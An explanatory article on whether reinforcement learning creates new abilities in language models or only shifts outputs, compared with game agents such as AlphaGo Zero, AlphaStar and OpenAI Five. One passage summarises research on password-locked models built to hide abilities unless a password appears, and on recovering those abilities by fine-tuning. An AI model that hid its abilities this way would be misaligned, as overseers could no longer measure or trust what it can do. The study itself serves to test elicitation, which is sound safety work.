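# Does reinforcement learning create capabilities or only shift outputs? Language models compared with game and control agents

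## What it means for training to add, reveal or remove a capability

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-reward attempts become more common. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play Atari video games and the board game Go above human level. Chatbot companies now use it on large language models, the text-predicting neural networks inside their products.

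Researchers disagree about whether RL affects language models in the same way as game-playing agents. Game-playing agents have often found strategies of their own. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a widespread belief that RL does the same for language models, but their experiments led them to reject it for the training methods of the time. Much of the disagreement comes from the systems' different starting points. A Go program can begin by playing random legal moves, in which case any skill it has at the end came from RL. A language model begins RL after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text that includes proofs, computer code and exam answers. If the model solves more mathematics problems after RL, it may have learned a new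 method, or RL may have made it use a method from pretraining more often. If it solves fewer, it may have lost the ability or only stopped showing it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether RL creates capabilities has no answer until someone specifies what the model could do beforehand.

### The training loop

RL adjusts a policy: a rule, here a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible next step. In Go the steps are legal moves. In a language model they are tokens, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

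$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as a finished game or a full written answer. The starting policy is the policy from which an RL run begins. It can be random, as in the Go example, or it can be a base model (a language model that has only been pretrained) or a base model that developers have trained further.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, and a rule or a second model scores each one. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) writes this in its simplest form as $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}_{\text{group}}$. The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative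 one less probable.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm changes the network's weights to favour the tokens in the four correct answers over those in the other twelve, limiting the size of each update. The changed policy then writes new answers, and the loop repeats. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Much of the dispute about language models depends on this fact. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), follows the same logic but trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, where GRPO uses the group average.

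The rules of Go supply the reward, but developers of language models have to build a source of reward. They do this during post-training, the term *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses for everything that follows large-scale pretraining on mainly web text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers by next-token prediction on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors also ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a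 reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used the RL algorithm PPO to train the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but this result doesn't show which problems either model can solve.

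Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $v$ is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the one it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price. RLHF ordinarily includes the same term. The training set held 7,473 grade-school arithmetic problems from a collection named GSM8K, 7,500 harder problems from one named MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can verify. For a model with 8 billion parameters the GSM8K score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. For one with 70 billion, which began at 93.5%, it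 did not move. An average score of this sort cannot separate a new method from an old one that the model now uses more often.

### Reliability and coverage

The word "ability" covers two quantities that training can push in opposite directions. Reliability is how often a single attempt succeeds. Coverage is how many problems a model can solve within a large, stated number of attempts. Researchers measure both with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Reliability is pass@1, and coverage is pass@k at a large k.

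The usual way of computing it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. The test had 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests that a correct program must pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Codex had not been trained with RL, so a gap this wide can exist in a model trained only to predict text. The gap arises because success rates vary so much between problems. For three example problems in the paper, a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

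If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The problem with a rate of 0.005 thus has a 39% chance of falling within 100 attempts. In practice $p$ is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n \geq k$ samples for each problem (they used $n=200$ and $k$ up to 100), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

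$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. Putting the measured rate $c/n$ straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so a lucky batch of samples raises the estimate less than an unlucky batch lowers it. For the problem with a true rate of 0.005, with 200 samples and $k=100$, this estimate averages about 33%, while the formula above averages the true value of 39%.

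The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twenty times as reliable as the untrained model but covers half as much. It performs better with up to 34 attempts, and the untrained model performs better from 35 attempts on. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a person who asks once and reads one answer, while the untrained model is better for someone with an automatic checker and the money for 256 attempts.

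The benefit of drawing many samples depends heavily on having a way to check them. Chen and colleagues' variant Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample and 77.5% when unit tests could pick a winner from 100. When they instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average token probability, the figure was 44.5%, so a user who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would have missed most of the extra coverage.

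Trades of this kind happen in real training runs. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports RLVR on one problem at a time with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. Retraining on one problem raised its success from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but success on a family of problems fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23 of 64. The average over the full test also fell, from 80.16 to 78.47. This example is weaker than the invented case because the drop to 23 of 64 is a loss of reliability but not necessarily of coverage. The pooled count does not show whether every problem in the family became somewhat harder for the model or a few dropped to zero.

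Coverage has its own weakness, because a model can succeed by guessing. With four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write a program that passes all its unit tests by guessing. In mathematics, however, the checker tests only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a faulty derivation that ends on the right number. The researchers therefore manually check the written reasoning for some of the hardest problems.

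### Four outcomes

Elicitation raises the probability of a behaviour that the starting policy could already produce. Capability creation lets the trained policy solve a problem that the starting policy could not solve in any feasible number of attempts. Suppression stops an ability from showing under ordinary prompts, but different prompts or light retraining will bring it back. If they do not, the outcome is loss. In the table above, problem A is a case of elicitation. Problem B could be suppression or loss, and no amount of sampling with the same prompt would show which.

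The type of training does not settle which outcome occurred. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, object to the common practice of treating SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. SFT on a stronger model's answers can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced, and RL under a heavy KL penalty may only reweight existing behaviour. Their test is whether training changed the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a finite budget. They also warn against inferring creation from a large jump in the score, because a rare but well-rewarded answer can suddenly become common. Telling the difference requires sampling the starting policy much more heavily. Some claims of creation include this check. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that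 a base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while an RL-trained version solved such problems within 16.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that helps interpret falling scores. By its definitions, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses one if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself, so it may ask for the style of a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. The absence of a capability is therefore hard to prove, because an untried prompt might work.

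Greenblatt and colleagues then built models with deliberately hidden abilities. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one when it did not, then tried to recover the strong behaviour without the password. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One demonstration cannot plausibly teach a network to program, so the skill must already have been present. This inference is less secure for an ordinary fine-tuned model. As the researchers point out, retraining such a model might put an ability back rather than uncover it, and they can rule this out for their own models only because they built them to hide the ability. Anyone claiming that an ability was suppressed should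 therefore report how much retraining was needed to recover it, and ideally how much a model that never had the ability would need to learn it.

Accidental suppression looks much the same from outside. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of training on a new one, but that the old knowledge could be recovered. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues found both suppression and loss in a single training run. They taught a network two sets of facts about fictitious people, then trained it only on new facts, whose answers overlapped with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly returned even though the network was not trained on those facts again, and finally declined slowly and permanently.

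The researchers argue that early updates push the network's internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction. This makes the network favour answers common among the new facts over the old answers, but leaves the differences between the old facts largely intact. Once the network has learned the new facts, training reverses the shared shift and the network can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared. A single measurement at the lowest point of a collapse can therefore make intact knowledge look erased. These findings concern factual recall under supervised training, and whether RL hides and erases skills in the same way is a separate question.

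### How many attempts count as "could already do it"

Li and Liu reject strict mathematical possibility as a test of capability because every base model would already pass it for every correct answer, and RL could never create anything. This is because a language model's output layer gives a probability above zero to practically every token, and so to practically every finite text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k has the same problem when k is astronomically large, since picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce the right solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random picking would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in $10^{500}$ attempts.

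A claim that a model could already do something should state how many attempts the model was given and the sampling settings used. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how much the model varies its outputs, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A coverage test run at the best temperature for a single attempt will miss solutions.

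A model that never solves a problem in a test may still have a nonzero probability of solving it. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 1,024 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. An RL run may make many more attempts. The sequential runs in *ReSI-Math* allowed up to 700 updates on one problem with 16 rollouts each, or 11,200 attempts. At the same success rate, that many attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one success, which is enough to give the algorithm something to reinforce. If a test for capability creation samples the starting policy less than the training run did, it is therefore open to the objection that RL may only have reinforced a solution the starting policy could already produce.

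Qu's experiment with three small language models shows that whether RL appears to create a capability can depend on which problems are used to test for it. Each model had learned two operations on five-digit strings to near perfection, rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit, but had seen no example that combined them. On 150 held-out problems that required both, none of the models produced a correct solution in 64 attempts per problem. After identical RL, two of them still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% of the problems on a single attempt. But Qu found that before RL, Gemma-3-1B had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. RL therefore created the ability to combine the operations if judged by the held-out test, but amplified a barely present ability if judged by the training prompts. The experiment is small and artificial,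 and the two models that stayed at zero may have been able to solve some problems too rarely for it to show up in the samples.

This difficulty doesn't arise for a Go program that starts from random moves. It too gives some probability to every brilliant game, but with 200 legal moves at each of 100 turns, a particular sequence comes up about once in $10^{230}$ games, so nobody would say the program had that skill before training. Base models are harder to classify because some of their rare successes appear after a few dozen attempts and others after thousands, so changing the cut-off changes which problems count as solvable before training.

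## Reinforcement learning from a random start in games and control

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known program to have learned from random moves and the clearest case of capability creation. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), its developers supplied the exact rules, the legal moves in each position and the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original, but no human games or advice on strategy. The network started with random weights and at first played at random.

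### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The network, with weights $\theta$, takes a board position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass). The number $v$, between −1 and 1, estimates the result for the player about to move, where 1 means a certain win. Both outputs are meaningless at the start of training.

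Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position within a simulation it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search tends to choose a move if it has turned out well so far, or if the network gives it a high probability and few simulations have tried it. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the average for every move on the path.

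After the last simulation, the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favours the most-visited move. Silver and colleagues report that these probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, so they treat search as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one.

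The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way, and the rules decide who won. Each position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

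The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small so that the network does not fit its data too closely.

Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations chose it. With $\tau=1$, the target for that move is 60%, so training raises its probability whether or not the player won. By contrast, GRPO in its simplest form gives a whole answer a single score, so training lowers the probability of every step in a failed answer, including the good ones.

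While training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind saved a new version of the network every 1,000 steps and tested it over 400 games against the best version so far. A new version that won more than 55% of those games became the best version and generated the next 25,000 training games. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets for the next network. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that each iteration improves performance slightly.

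The loop can start from random play because even a random game of Go has a winner, so a batch of attempts never consists entirely of failures. The program also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. This lets it try moves that the network would almost never propose, and the search can still reject those that turn out badly.

### How strong it became, and where the strength lay

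The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had learned first from human games and then beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the resulting player on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same algorithm but began by training on human games. In a direct match, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

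To test how much human examples would have helped, the researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves correctly in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network of the same size. It was also the stronger player early on, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. Because the two networks had the same design, the comparison is good evidence that imitation alone produced a weaker player than self-play did. It is weaker evidence against starting with imitation and then adding RL. AlphaGo Master, which is a closer test of that approach, trailed the self-play program by much less.

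The 49.0% also shows how much of professional play the program had worked out from the rules. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It discovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later favored previously unknown variations. Yet it learned "ladders" only much later in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

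AlphaGo Zero's rating reflects both its trained network and the search it runs during a game. When the researchers removed the search and played the network's most probable move, the rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. That is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and had beaten the European champion, so training had taken the network alone from random play to roughly that level. The other 2,130 points came from search during play. By the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, but the formula is hardly reliable for a gap that large.

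### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws and cut the search to 800 simulations per move during training (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, puts the number of possible positions at about $10^{71}$ for shogi and $10^{47}$ for chess. The strongest existing chess and shogi programs depended on evaluation rules that people had written and refined by hand.

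| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
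| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times are due more to the hardware than to the ease of the task. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, which works out to about 1,360 games per second for chess.

The first chess match gave each program a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish may not have played at full strength. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports a longer match with three hours per game and an extra 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Its advantage therefore cannot come from searching more positions,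 and is explained by its network having learned which continuations were worth examining.

### Learning without search

AlphaZero's search depends on being able to try a move, look at the result and go back. Other agents have learned from a random start without it. An early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learned Atari video games from the images on the screen. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, here the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the situation that follows:

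$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If an action leads to a situation with a high estimate, the action's own estimate rises, so a reward gradually raises the estimates of the earlier actions that led to it. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to discover alternatives.

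DQN also stores its past experience and trains on random samples from the store. When DeepMind switched this feature off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The researchers measured each game on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional human games tester 100%:

$$100\times\frac{\text{DQN score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

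Everything above zero on this scale is improvement over random play, which is a cleaner baseline than any language-model benchmark offers.

OpenAI Five extended learning without search to Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires around 20,000 decisions, each with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, and much of the map is hidden. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a network of about 159 million parameters with PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. Training took 180 days over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

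Winning or losing gives little feedback on the 20,000 decisions in a match. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events such as gathering resources, and Berner and colleagues call these extra rewards important for successful training. Team members who knew the game chose which events to reward, so OpenAI Five had more human guidance than AlphaGo Zero, though it still had no human matches to imitate.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, in two straight games. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, partly to see whether creative players could find a way to beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that human teams abandoned. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that the teams finished, or 99.0%.

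A second Dota experiment bears on the role of the starting policy. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, OpenAI repeatedly changed the game version and the network, carrying the trained weights across each change. It then trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues conclude that the original, despite its months of earlier training, had levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach.

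### Why these tasks suit reinforcement learning

A board game comes with a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero's search uses the exact rules to determine the position after each move and to score finished games, so there are no scoring errors for the program to exploit. The Dota agent learned inside the real game engine. Few tasks outside games have a simulator that matches the conditions of actual use so completely.

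Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable for learning, because the agent always faces an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and gets no indication of which moves were better. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, which added some variety.

Single-player games have no opponent to match the agent's skill, and random exploration can fail in them completely. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, studied Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games with very rare rewards. An agent acting mostly at random seldom reaches a reward, so it has little to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea started some attempts from points that human players had reached, and results improved substantially. The agent still had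 to find its own actions, but rewards were now close enough for it to reach. So even in games, a random start is enough only if random behaviour sometimes succeeds, or if an evenly matched opponent guarantees that somebody wins.

The agent also needs a large amount of recent experience. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that training on data from a policy only eight versions old, a lag of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI therefore kept thousands of games running at once and sent their data for training about once a minute. An agent that had to wait for a laboratory result or a human judgement after each attempt would learn far more slowly.

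A simulator, an equal opponent and games that took little compute were not enough to produce a strong Go program. Silver and colleagues note that two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Those programs trained a function to predict territory or the winner, whereas AlphaGo Zero also used search to produce a better target for every move. Search probably accounts for much of the difference, but AlphaGo Zero also had a far larger network and far more compute, so the comparison doesn't show how much search contributed.

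### What larger networks add

Network design alone can greatly change how much an agent learns from the same experience. DeepMind trained four networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and combined each with the same search. A residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and evaluate positions gained about 600 more.

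In 2022, researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt found that the performance of AlphaZero-style agents followed a power law in network size, as The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* reports, so each doubling in size multiplied the measure of performance by the same factor. Language models show similar regularities during pretraining.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or rewards. Most RL research had used networks of two to five layers, but this paper tried up to 1,024. It used contrastive RL, in which the network learns to tell whether an action belongs to a path that reaches a given goal. The agent generates its own examples as it explores, because any place it reaches can count as the goal of the path that led there. Deeper networks improved performance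 on the simulated tasks by a factor of 2 to 50.

Deeper networks also produced different movements. According to The Decoder, a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it vaulted over a wall in a U-shaped maze where a 64-layer network had failed. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. Every agent started without any skill, and a larger network using the same method could learn a solution that a smaller one did not find, so the shallow agents' failures did not show the limit of what RL could create in that environment.

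Depth does not help every form of RL, however. The Decoder reports that traditional RL methods gained nothing from extra layers in these experiments. Contrastive RL gained little when the agent learned from a fixed collection of past data and could not act for itself. This may be because a deeper network improves the agent partly by taking it to new places, where it collects new data to learn from. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers have done only limited tests on unfamiliar combinations of start and goal.

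### Narrow skill and adversarial opponents

AlphaZero is a general training method, but DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and nothing one network learned passed to the others. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, its games left out items that let a player control several units at once, and it bought items according to hand-written scripts.

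Even within a single game, an agent with a very high rating can handle some positions badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learns by self-play. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well themselves.

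The adversaries also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not specific to KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn the strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without computer help. Self-play probably explains why the weakness survived. An agent trains on positions that arise in games against copies of itself, and two strong players may hardly ever reach the unusual positions the attack depends on. If so, millions more games would do little to correct the error.

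This result also makes OpenAI's four days of public games less reassuring. Twenty-nine human teams beat OpenAI Five, but people playing for a few days are a much weaker test than an algorithm that can play the same opponent repeatedly until it finds a flaw. Go programs had also seemed secure against human players before the attack.

Adversarial training, which includes the attack in the training games, did not remove the core vulnerability in the KataGo agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Such training should give an agent ample chance to learn the right responses, because KataGo's developers and other researchers can generate games against an adversary as easily as games of self-play.

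## Game agents trained first on human play, and agents that lose skill during training

AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, learned from human games before RL. Language models also learn from human data before RL, so such agents are a closer comparison for them than agents that start from random moves. An agent that starts RL with human skills can build on them, but it can also lose some of them during training.

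### AlphaGo's two policy networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a 13-layer network to predict the moves of strong players in 160,000 games from the KGS server. This imitation network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. DeepMind then copied its weights into a second network of the same design and trained the copy with RL by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The algorithm made the copy's moves more probable if it had won the game and less probable if it had lost. This stage took one day and about 1.28 million games.

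When the two networks played each other without search, the RL network won more than 80% of the games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

AlphaGo, like AlphaGo Zero after it, used a policy network to guide a tree search. The network trained to imitate human moves guided the search better than the one trained with RL. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL optimises for the single best one.

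A network that concentrates its probability on a few moves would harm a search that uses a formula like AlphaGo Zero's. The formula gives an untried move a bonus proportional to the network's probability for that move and to the square root of the number of simulations. If RL cuts a good move's probability from 10% to 0.1%, the search needs 10,000 times as many simulations to give it the same bonus. In practice, the search may never try the move.

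This is an early case of better reliability with what looks like poorer coverage. The RL network played better when it had to commit to one move, but a search that could check many moves worked better with candidates from the imitation network. The parallel is loose because the explanation is a conjecture, not based on a count of the good moves each network would have proposed. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since the two networks had the same design and so ran at the same speed. Speed did matter in another test, where averaging a network's output over eight rotations and reflections of the board let it win 69% of games without search but only 5% with search, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

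RL still contributed to the finished program. DeepMind had the RL network play against itself, took 30 million positions from separate games, and trained a value network to predict the winner from each one. Adding this network to the search raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from 2,416 to 2,890. A value network derived from the RL policy also worked better than one derived from the imitation policy. AlphaGo Zero later did not need candidate moves learned from human play, perhaps because training its network to match the search's move probabilities kept it from narrowing in the same way.

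### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699 on the official online ladder, above 84% of ranked players.

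After 44 days of RL, AlphaStar's ratings with the game's three factions were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. Under the ladder's rating formula, an agent at the earlier average would beat one at the later average about once in 58,000 games. The formula is less reliable for a gap this large, but the gap is still hard to explain by more consistent play alone.

DeepMind discouraged its agents from moving away from human play during RL. The training objective penalized KL divergence from the imitation policy, and the agents sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. RL therefore discourages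 aircraft before the agent can discover their value, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that a good air strategy needs.

A smaller experiment, on one map and with a fixed amount of training, separated the contributions:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
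| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

RL without human data scored below the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Plain RL added only 84 points to imitation. Adding the penalty, which restrained the policy, raised the score by another 380, probably because the agent kept trying human strategies that it would otherwise have dropped. RL without human data might have done better with much more training.

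### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Few games come with a large archive of recorded human actions. Online videos of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them, show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI paid people to play while it recorded their keyboard and mouse input. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the missing actions. OpenAI trained a policy on the labelled video to predict a player's next action, much as a base model learns to predict the next token.

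OpenAI then used RL to train agents to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Obtaining one requires a long chain of intermediate items, and the agents earned a reward for each. OpenAI ran RL for about 1.3 million games from several starting policies. One of them, the early-game model, was the pretrained policy further trained to imitate videos about the first minutes of play.

| Starting policy | Total reward | Furthest progress |
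|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Never collected logs reliably |
| Pretrained | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Early-game model | 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game model, no KL penalty | Stalled after 100,000 games | Made crafting tables |

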